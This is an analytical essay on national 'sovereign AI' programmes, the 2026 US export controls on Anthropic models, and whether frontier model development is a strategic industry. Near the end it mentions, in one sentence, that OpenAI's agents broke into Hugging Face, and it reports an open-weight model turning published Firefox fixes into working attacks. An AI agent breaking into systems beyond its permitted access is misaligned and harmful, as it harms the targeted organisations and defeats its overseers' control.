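Language and law are two reasons to build a national model. Software designed around English splits a Hindi or Tamil sentence into many more tokens than its English equivalent, which makes it more expensive to process. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, argues that models built around Indian languages can be more efficient, according to NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*. Renting a foreign model can also expose data to foreign law. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports a warning from the Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, that American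 authorities can demand data that Microsoft and Amazon store in the UK.

Armed forces also want to run models on their own computers, with no outside connection. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from the Paris company Mistral on French-controlled machines. Any open-weight model can run this way, so secrecy alone doesn't require a French model, but an army may not trust one that a rival state's companies trained.

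Finally, governments hope to build an industry. Most AI products in India are foreign and run on foreign clouds, which sends much of the revenue abroad. That loss of revenue is a better argument for supporting AI applications than for training models, since OpenAI still loses more than a dollar for every dollar it earns.

### The June cutoff as a test

The June export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 surprised foreign customers. A week earlier, Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT services company, had announced a partnership that included 50,000 Claude licences, according to *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026).

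Good relations with Washington did not protect countries from the order. India had joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and critical minerals, in February. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the EU was preparing to join when the order came. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said that safety measures should not discriminate against trusted partners and challenged anyone to find a more trusted partner than Europe.

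Other governments reacted in much the same way. According to Fortune (2026), Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed the danger of relying on a few American providers. President Emmanuel Macron of France said it was a "good thing" that US officials recognised the risks of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed, according to Newsday (2026). An Indian official said the government would raise the matter through diplomats. In the House of Lords, the British minister Baroness Lloyd spoke of developing "technologies that no one else can do without", which would give Britain something to bargain with.

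At the G7 summit on 17 June, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). But the first trusted partners to regain access to Mythos 5, on 26 June, were American institutions. The same day, OpenAI limited the preview of its next model to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

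The fear of a cutoff is therefore realistic, since an ally can lose a model overnight because of an unrelated domestic concern in the United States. But the episode is weaker evidence that every ally should train its own model, because Anthropic's other models kept working, as did OpenAI's and Google's. A bank in Mumbai that lost Fable would probably have switched to an older Claude model, not an Indian one. Pankit Desai, who runs the Indian security company Sequretek, said that losing Fable would make hardly any difference but that losing Mythos was a setback. No national programme had a model that could replace Mythos.

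A national model would be more useful if the US government cut off access to all American models for months. That has not happened, but it has been easier to imagine since June.

### India

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 104 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years. According to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026), 44% of the budget is for computing power and 19% is for models, with most of the rest going to startups, applications and training.

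Actual spending has been far lower. The mission spent about $2 million in the year to March 2025. The government budgeted 20 billion rupees for the following year, then cut that to 8 billion, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). The budget for the year to March 2027 is 10 billion rupees, or about $115 million.

Anthropic will spend about $29 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2026 if it spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. India's annual AI budget equals about a day and a half of that spending.

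The mission mostly subsidises access to chips that private data centres own. By June 2026 it had more than 45,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train and run models). Users had been paying 65 rupees (about 75 cents) an hour per GPU, roughly a third of the global average, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). Financial Express cites a report that nearly 80% of the GPUs sit unused. Few Indian startups train models, and the big IT companies prefer global clouds. More subsidised chips would not solve either problem. But Krishnan wants to extend the subsidy from training models to running them, which may use some of the spare capacity.

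#### Sarvam

The Bengaluru startup Sarvam is the mission's best-known developer. It received the largest early subsidy, worth about $11 million, to use 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. By February 2026 its support had reached 2.47 billion rupees ($29 million), according to Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). In return, the government may get shares worth roughly as much, a 1–2% stake in a company that investors were valuing at $1.5 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

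Sarvam adapted its earlier model from one by Mistral. In early 2026 it released Sarvam 105B, an open-weight model it had trained from scratch in India. Artificial Analysis gave the model 18 on its general index in *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 51 in January, and gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model of about the same size, scored 33. Sarvam 105B did better at some multi-step office tasks, but it completed only 1.5% of a set of hard programming tasks and often gave false answers when it should have declined to answer.

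Sarvam is best at speech recognition, which that index doesn't measure. Its system covers all 22 languages listed in the Indian constitution and handles telephone calls in which people mix languages. The agency that runs Aadhaar, India's identity system, is installing Sarvam's tools on its own secure computers so that people can use the service by voice. This is a sensible use of a small budget, and it requires good language data more than a frontier model.

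The Indian government is supporting Sarvam's work on a trillion-parameter model, and by August it had chosen 20 model proposals to support, eight of them for small models (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026)). Officials want a larger budget for the mission's second phase.

### South Korea

South Korea chose its national developers through a contest. The science ministry judged five teams, aiming to narrow them to two. The state lends the teams chips but does not own the companies.

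In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, for failing on independence, though it had passed the performance tests, according to Digital Today. Critics had pointed out that Naver's model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry also eliminated a second team, NC AI, and later let the startup Motif Technologies join.

In August, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage survived the second round and Motif did not (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The result was awkward because Motif 3 had the highest score of the four models on the Artificial Analysis index. But performance tests counted for only 40 of the 100 points, experts' opinions for 35 and users' for 25. At Motif's request, the ministry published the details, which showed that SK Telecom had come first with 70.6 points and Motif last with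 65.8 (Kim, 2026). The scoring makes sense for choosing a model that offices and factories will use, but less sense for reaching the frontier.

Motif 3 scored 47 on the index, against 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In January the best Korean model scored 32, against 51 for GPT-5.2, so the gap has narrowed from 19 points to 16, according to 이 in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. If the scores are comparable, Korea's best model in August still scored lower than GPT-5.2 did in January.

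That is a good result for the resources involved. Each surviving team gets about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, up from 768 in the first half of the year, while a frontier training run needs at least ten times as many. The support is worth 120 billion won in total, a little over $80 million, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 ‘3파전’*. The teams belong to or work with established companies, so they spend more than the state gives them, but even LG is much smaller than Google.

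According to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung cited the new export controls as a reason for South Korea to have its own powerful model. He also said there was agreement on moving away from picking a few winners. Money Today (2026) reports that the ministry is considering a major restructuring because the gap to the frontier is still large. The June cutoff seems to have made the programme more ambitious, but the ministry has not yet announced the funding.

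### The European Union and Mistral

The EU's main plan is to build computing capacity, not a model. In 2025 the Commission proposed four or five "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. By November 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was planning seven, at a cost of about €30 billion ($35 billion), according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*.

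Private investors are supposed to pay most of the cost. Under the Commission's proposal, the EU would cover up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the host countries would at least match that. European developers could rent capacity without going to an American cloud company, though Nvidia would probably supply most of the chips. The plan costs only slightly more than Anthropic's computing bill for 2026, and its seven sites would also serve scientists and ordinary companies. Bertuzzi found that European governments differ in how much they are willing to spend on reducing their dependence.

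Mistral, founded in 2023, is the European company closest to being a frontier developer. It is privately owned, and the French state is mainly a customer and, through the public bank Bpifrance, a small investor. Its largest backer in 2025 was the Dutch company ASML, which put €1.3 billion into a €1.7 billion funding round. ASML's investment exceeds the budget of India's five-year programme. Mistral also announced a data centre south of Paris that would start with 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

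Mistral's models have not kept up with the leaders. All four models in South Korea's contest outscored the main European models on the Artificial Analysis index in August. In late October Mistral published Large 4, a much larger open-weight model with a trillion parameters, The Next Web reported. Size alone does not show how good it is, and Chinese developers had published larger models months earlier.

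### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Emirati government builds models itself. Its Technology Innovation Institute, a research body that Abu Dhabi owns, released the open-weight Falcon 180B in September 2023 after training it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. The institute rated its performance between that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then the best model. If that was right, Falcon 180B was probably closer to the frontier than any national model is now. Abu Dhabi pledged $300 million to a Falcon foundation in 2024, but the institute has since concentrated on smaller models.

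MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university, built K2 Think in 2025 by further training Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which was cheaper than training a model from scratch. The university said K2 Think matched far larger models in mathematics. Researchers at ETH Zurich replied that some of the test problems had been in K2 Think's training data. MBZUAI has since trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch.

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which runs data centres and develops ALLaM, a model designed for Arabic. Like the Emirati models, ALLaM is useful for a language that American developers serve less well, but it is not near the frontier. In August 2026, only American, Chinese and South Korean models scored above 40 on the Artificial Analysis index.

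Both countries have put far more money into American AI than into these models. Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI was ten times the Falcon pledge. The UAE is also building a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, where OpenAI is to be a main customer. Gulf governments hope that hosting American companies will make their countries too valuable to cut off. The strategy also ties them closely to Washington. In November 2025 the US government approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for Humain and the same number for the Emirati company G42, subject to security conditions.

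The table compares the programmes. The index scores from early 2026 and August may not be directly comparable.

| Programme | State money | Computing power | State's role | Best model and the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | $1.2 billion over five years, mostly unspent | 45,000 shared GPUs | Subsidises developers and may take small stakes | 18 against 51, early 2026 |
| South Korea | Over $80 million in chip support for the current round | About 1,000 B200s per team | Runs the contest and lends chips | 47 against 63, August 2026 |
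| EU and France | A minority share of €30 billion for gigafactories | Seven sites planned; Mistral has its own | Co-funds data centres and buys from Mistral | Below all four Korean models, August 2026 |
| UAE | $300 million for Falcon, plus university funding | Falcon 180B used up to 4,096 chips | Owns developers and data centres | 40 or less against 63, August 2026 |

### A joint project of middle-sized countries

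No country in the table is spending enough to reach the frontier alone, so some people have suggested that several should combine their efforts. Belfield's plan for an allied project included the United States. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) considers a project without the United States. Leicht doubts that governments would try this, but works out what a serious attempt would need.

The case for a joint project assumes that the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and that the United States is too unpredictable to be relied on to share them. If both assumptions are right, a country needs a stake in a frontier model whatever the cost. Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, which together have plenty of money, skilled people, electricity and room for data centres. Governments would own the new company, as they did Airbus in its early years, and could sell some of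 their shares if it succeeded.

#### Cost

Leicht estimates a cost of $500 billion over four years and warns that his figures are rough. About 3 million Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to house them would cost up to $300 billion. Staff would cost $65 billion, because researchers who left an American company would want cash to replace shares worth millions. Another $80 billion would go on lower electricity bills, payments to towns near data centres and other measures to keep voters' support. Most of the rest would buy existing companies such as Mistral and rent computers until the new ones were ready.

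This would cost $125 billion a year, about half a percent of the founding members' combined economic output. They could afford it, since they spent much more during Covid. But the annual cost is also about 14 times the planned cost of all seven gigafactories, which governments are already arguing over.

#### Speed

Leicht thinks the project could release a frontier model within about two years of starting if everything went well, which is optimistic. Musk's xAI had the money and the chips, yet ended up renting its Colossus data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The American companies also use their own models to speed up research, and a newcomer would need to buy access to those models until it had a good one of its own.

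#### Coordination

Every government would want a data centre, jobs and a say in decisions. Washington could also offer one member guaranteed access to American models in return for leaving. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. He suggests that members permanently hand over most of their money and computing sites at the start. This would make leaving expensive, but it would also make it harder to persuade parliaments to join.

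#### American chips

The project would depend on Nvidia for its chips, and the US government could block the sales. Leicht proposes countering this with a threat to withhold things American companies need, above all ASML's lithography machines. He hopes that Nvidia would then lobby Washington not to interfere with the project.

The threat is only partly credible, because chipmakers could keep using the lithography machines they already have for some time, while a project without chips would stop almost at once. ASML also makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, which gives Washington leverage over those machines too. A joint project would depend on American chips instead of American models, though Washington could not disable chips it had already let the project buy.

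The strongest argument against the project is that its two assumptions may be wrong. If good models remain easy to buy, $500 billion would do more good if spent on helping hospitals and factories use them. Leicht himself prefers access agreements and faster adoption for now.

### Building on open-weight models

A country can also run someone else's open-weight model, which no foreign government can switch off. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly three to nine months since mid-2023, according to an Artificial Analysis talk in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*.

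After the June cutoff, Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, urged his government to get organisations to use smaller open-source models, both Indian and Chinese. He did not want it to spend tens of billions of dollars on the largest ones (The Indian Express, *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order*, 2026). The Indian government already uses open-weight models internally to keep data in the country. In November even Sarvam announced a service selling access to DeepSeek, Kimi and other foreign models (Aryan, *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*, 2026). Critics objected that the state was paying Sarvam to build an Indian alternative. Krishnan replied that AI companies need revenue and that the service was separate from Sarvam's work on its own model.

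Leicht objects to any plan that settles for second best, because a model several months behind won't be enough if Washington withholds the most important models, and a country can rent the best ones if it doesn't. But the June cutoff fit neither case. It was short and covered two models, and many users needed only an adequate substitute. For such interruptions, a server set up in advance with a good open-weight model is an inexpensive backup.

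Openly published models offer weaker protection against a long cutoff, particularly if Beijing stops Chinese companies from publishing their best models. Existing copies would still work but would fall further behind newer models each month. Countries also need staff who can test a foreign model, adapt it to local languages and repair its faults. Staff can learn these skills partly by training domestic models.

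This gives the national programmes a more modest purpose than matching OpenAI. Motif 3 was the sixth-best open-weight model in the world in August, and Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models. If South Korea and France keep releasing open-weight models, other countries will be able to download models that are neither American nor Chinese.

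## Arguments about how soon, and whether, the industry becomes strategic

The United States, China and the EU all spend more public money on chips and data centres than on building models. Some people agree with this priority because they consider model development too small, too young or too easy to copy to count as strategic. Others expect investors to abandon model development, or suspect that companies call it strategic to get government help. The strength of these arguments depends a good deal on how fast AI improves.

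### The sector is too small

The argument from size goes like this:

1. Governments give lasting support and protection to industries that are very large.
2. OpenAI and Anthropic together will have revenue equal to about 5% of chip sales in 2026.
3. Governments therefore have no reason to treat model development as they treat chips.

In 2022 the sector looked tiny. That year, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier estimated that the final training run for GPT-3, which OpenAI had published in May 2020, used about $12 million of computing power, with a likely range of $5 million to $33 million. Experiments and failed attempts brought the total to about $49 million, less than half the price of one of ASML's EUV machines. The core team had 25 people.

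Cottier was 85% confident that only companies specialising in machine learning, with more than $10 million in capital, had publicly built such models in the first two years. Some had worked with universities or state bodies, but he knew of no university, very small company or state laboratory that had built one alone.

A developer that wants to lead now has to spend far more than a few years ago. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. At that rate, it spends as much as GPT-3's computing cost in about eleven hours, although part of the money goes on serving customers.

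Growth has weakened the second premise, but the first was always wrong. When the United States and Japan signed their chip agreement in 1986, world chip sales were $26 billion, or close to $80 billion in today's money. OpenAI and Anthropic will take in slightly more than that this year. To match the 1986 chip industry as a share of world output, they would need to double their revenue, and it isn't certain that they will, even after fivefold growth in 2026.

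Missile designers needed chips even when the chip market was tiny, so an industry's revenue is a poor measure of how much others depend on it.

A better version of the argument is that other industries don't yet depend on any particular frontier model. No industry is known to have stalled during the 18 days Claude Fable 5 was offline. But that was because customers could use something else, so this version depends on how easily they can replace a model, not on the size of the sector.

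### Industries take decades to become strategic

Chips took about sixty years to pass all four tests. GPT-3 is six years old, so by this argument model development is still decades away from passing them. The table compares how long governments took to respond to each technology. Counting from 2017, when Google researchers published the design GPT-3 is based on, would add three years to each figure for language models.

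| Government response | Chips, from the integrated circuit (1958–59) | Language models, from GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Military purchase | 3–4 years: the US government bought all American output in 1962 | About 5 years: Pentagon contracts with four frontier developers in mid-2025, after tests in 2023 |
| Trade policy | 27–28 years: the agreement with Japan in 1986 | About 5 years: the order promoting AI exports in July 2025 |
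| Export control | 63–64 years: the limits on China in 2022 | Under 5 years: the rule on model weights in January 2025. About 6 years: the letter on Fable 5 in June 2026 |

The chip column overstates how long export controls took to arrive. Western governments restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, long before the current limits on China. The two trade policies also had different aims, since the 1986 agreement protected American companies from a competitor and the 2025 order helped them sell abroad.

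Governments responded faster to language models partly because they had already dealt with chips. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic the kind of letter it had been sending to chip companies for years. It had the staff and legal powers, and had identified a rival, before the first frontier model existed. The speed of its response is therefore weak evidence that the country already depends on these models.

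The early controls also didn't last. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule within months, and the controls on Fable lasted 18 days. Rhodium Group called the rule's design highly interventionist and warned that some of its chip limits could become obsolete as AI changed.

Six years is long enough to disprove the claim that governments always take decades to act, but not to show sustained state action. Someone writing in 1986 could easily have listed machine tools beside chips as strategic industries, and that would look like a mistake now.

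The chip and language model industries also developed in a different order. In 1965, six or seven years after the invention of the integrated circuit, the chip market was still tiny and the government was the main customer. At about the same age, the two leading model developers have roughly a hundred times that market's revenue, adjusted for inflation, and governments are minor customers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI had reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet. Model development may therefore gain economic weight much sooner than chips did, while militaries may come to depend on it later, so the chip industry's timetable is not much use for predicting either.

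### Models are too easy to replace

The strongest case against treating model development as strategic concerns scarcity:

1. A supplier is a lasting chokepoint only if the customers it cuts off need years to replace it.
2. Open-weight models match the best closed ones within months, and the price of any given ability falls quickly.
3. Control of frontier models therefore gives no lasting power over others, and chips remain the strategic layer.

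#### How fast others catch up

DeepMind trained a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of GPT-3's publication, but an openly shared model of equal quality, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months, according to Rethink Priorities. Only approved researchers could download OPT-175B. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag for open-weight models of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The fall from 23 months is too large to be mainly the result of differences in method between these figures.

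Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in some abilities. In October 2026 Epoch found that the best open-weight model for cyber work, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Even the longest of these lags is much shorter than the decade or more a country would need to copy advanced chipmaking.

Cottier also found that Meta's final training run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh as much as OpenAI's, largely because Meta used better chips. Computing power was still the main obstacle for everyone who tried to build such a model, followed by a shortage of experienced engineers. The necessary ideas were mostly public. Cottier concluded that anyone who wanted to limit the spread of these models should concentrate on computing power, because it was easier to control than data or ideas.

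Leading developers publish less now, as Cottier expected. That would make copying harder if followers couldn't also train on the leaders' answers.

#### How fast prices fall

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents in a year and less than a cent in two. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell far faster than the average, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

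*The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year. It also cites earlier work in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and about threefold on another. Buyers can therefore expect prices to fall quickly, but at different rates for different kinds of work.

These figures are the cost of running a model as good as an existing one, but building a better one is getting more expensive. Epoch found that spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A hospital that needs last year's abilities will soon pay very little for them, while a country that wants its own frontier developer must spend more each year.

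In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) goes further, arguing that open models have already reached the frontier and that training large models gives a company no lasting advantage. One of his main examples is DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost under $6 million to train. But that figure covers only a final run and leaves out experiments and earlier attempts, which brought GPT-3's total to four times the cost of its final run. His claim that open models have caught up also conflicts with the lags that Epoch measured.

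Grogan's point about the shift from bigger pretraining runs to post-training and longer reasoning is better supported, but the shift doesn't seem to have made it any cheaper to lead. Anthropic and OpenAI still need more computing power every year, though they use it differently.

Differences in computing capacity and chip supply strengthen the case that chips are the strategic part of the industry. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch's *Economic impact of AI* puts China's exposure to disruptions in chip supply at 2.7 times that of the United States. Countries that download open-weight models still depend on chips to run them.

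#### When a few months matter

The main reply is that a state may need the best model at a particular moment, and an equally good one six months later may not help. Replacement takes about four months on average, but much can change in that time when progress is fast.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the first months of 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on this index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had cyber abilities like those of Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed officials in Washington and changed policy there. GPT-5 had not caused similar alarm. An 8-point difference can therefore affect whether officials want to hold a model back.

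The size of the gap depends on how fast the frontier moves:

gap in ability = lag × pace of progress

Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. For models without such reasoning, the pace was 6 points a year. A four-month lag produces a gap of 2 points at the slower pace and almost 5 at the faster one. The measured gap of 8 points suggests that the frontier was moving even faster in early 2026. If AI began to speed up AI research and the pace tripled to 42 points a year, the same lag would produce a gap of 14 points.

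Followers would also get help from AI, but from older models. Their lag in months might stay the same while the gap in ability grew. A leader could also lengthen the lag by keeping its best model for its own researchers. The second premise would then fail, because the model available to others after four months would no longer be an adequate replacement.

It is unclear how close this is. Claude writes more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, but writing code is only part of research. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, which are serious weaknesses in a researcher.

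A lead also gives a country only limited protection. Firefox's developers publish fixes to the browser's code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A better American model would help defenders find flaws first, but users would still be exposed until they received the update.

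The argument that models are easy to replace is therefore good for most uses of AI today, but weaker for cyber operations and AI research. If AI research sped up, models wouldn't necessarily replace chips as the strategic layer. Researchers need chips to run experiments, so chips would probably become more valuable too.

### Investors may lose faith

Another argument is that the industry will shrink before governments come to depend on it:

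1. Frontier developers need investors' money because they spend more than they earn.
2. Much of this money comes from suppliers, who get it back when the developers buy computing power.
3. Investors will eventually stop paying for this, and the developers will then have to cut back or fail.

Grogan explains how the second premise could inflate valuations. A cloud company buys shares in a developer at a price the two agree, and the developer spends the money on the cloud company's computers. Later investors take the first price as their starting point. The cloud company gains from both the higher share price and the sales, so it has less reason than an ordinary investor to insist that the developer spend carefully. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic and by February 2026 valued its stake at $60.6 billion, based partly on its own assumptions.

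This worry was reasonable when Grogan wrote in March 2026, but it applies less to Anthropic now. Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market, so Amazon doesn't set their price, and its operating loss for the first nine months was only 4% of revenue. The worry still applies to OpenAI, which loses more than it earns.

The leading companies also show little sign of unused capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. The big cloud companies' capital expenditure had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Strong demand doesn't rule out a crash, since customers might use less if developers raised prices enough to cover their costs.

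Falling prices would make a crash hard to manage. If competitors cut prices 13-fold in a year, a developer that kept selling the same model would need 13 times as many sales to earn the same revenue. It can avoid this by releasing better models, but those cost more to develop. A developer short of money therefore can't stop training and rely on sales of its existing model for long.

But even if investors left, governments might step in, as the US government did when American chipmakers struggled. SEMATECH and the trade agreement with Japan both followed the chipmakers' losses in the mid-1980s, and the government took its stake in Intel when the company was weak.

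To rescue a developer, officials would need to believe that they were about to lose something they couldn't get elsewhere. If OpenAI failed, they could still buy models from Google, so they might let it fail. They might be more worried if a crash caused several developers to fail together and left only one or two American suppliers, because each survivor would be much harder to replace.

### Companies gain from talk of a race

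Some critics doubt claims that the industry is strategically important because the companies encouraging officials to believe the country is in a race also benefit from that belief. In these critics' view, companies use the word "strategic" mostly to win light regulation, cheap power and public contracts.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win at AI. In 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote of a global competition that policy would decide. That year Congress considered but did not pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose to China.

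Abiri argues that the idea depends on three assumptions:

- A faster country gets a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow innovation a great deal.
- The extra speed makes the country safer overall.

He rejects all three. On the first, he points out that the measured gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Percentages like these can understate the gap, but even a nine-month lead is a short one to give up rules permanently for. On the second, he says that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, though much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules.

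Companies have asked for more than light regulation. According to the AI Now Institute, Biden-era policies, including an October 2024 national security memorandum, were intended to spread the use of AI widely across government and remove obstacles to the industry's expansion. The Trump administration then promoted American AI exports. Both administrations presented support for the industry as a matter of national strength.

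Talk of a race can also justify opposite policies, so it can't settle much by itself. Nvidia's supporters say the United States must sell chips to China to stop Huawei from taking the market, while its critics say the country must stop selling them to stay ahead. According to the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen and Meg Rithmire argue that the American picture of a race hides what is being contested. They think the outcome may depend more on how widely a country uses AI than on who has the best model. If so, subsidising adoption would do more good than helping a frontier developer.

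The charge that AI companies call their industry strategic to win government favours is a good reason to distrust what they say about themselves, but it can't show that they are wrong. American chipmakers also asked for protection in the 1980s, and chips were strategic. Strategic status has also contributed to outcomes the companies didn't want, including the shutdown of Anthropic's newest models and the delay of OpenAI's in June 2026.

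Even if every company exaggerates the race, Abiri's own view implies that the technology matters to national security. He thinks future models could help small groups make biological weapons and so need strict oversight. The most trustworthy evidence comes from people with nothing to sell, such as the military users who told the BBC that Claude was a critical tool.

### How soon AI might change the answer

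Forecasts of AI progress affect most of these arguments, and recent forecasts have mostly been too low. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, did badly, as did the public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, a level the companies had passed by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

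Todd's own forecast was also too low. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. But revenue and benchmark performance are easier to measure than usefulness at work, and Epoch's test of that found much less impressive results. Eighteen months of underestimates also don't prove that the next forecasts will be too low.

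The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been among the more cautious. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, largely because AI had advanced quickly in mathematics. Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof but nobody can quickly check whether a research programme was a good idea.

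The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. In such an explosion, AI would improve AI research, which would produce better AI and speed up research again, until AI was better than any human expert.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Consequence if right |
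|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 | A lead of a few months could become decisive this decade |
| Erdil | About a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029; full automation of work around 2040, as a median estimate | Followers probably keep catching up for years, and chips remain the main chokepoint |

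The two forecasts are closer than their dates make them look, because they describe different milestones. AI could match the best researchers in 2029 and still need another decade to automate all work, including physical jobs. New events also quickly make forecasts outdated. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), recorded on 3 July, carries a note that it was made before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

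Governments can act before deciding who is right. Even Erdil's forecast leaves a one-in-five chance of an enormous change within about two years, and governments prepare for wars and epidemics they consider less likely. A government that agrees with Erdil could reasonably put most of its money into chips and wider use of AI, and a smaller amount into secure access to the best models. One that agrees with Patel has little time to arrange that access, since a data centre or a new developer can take years to build.
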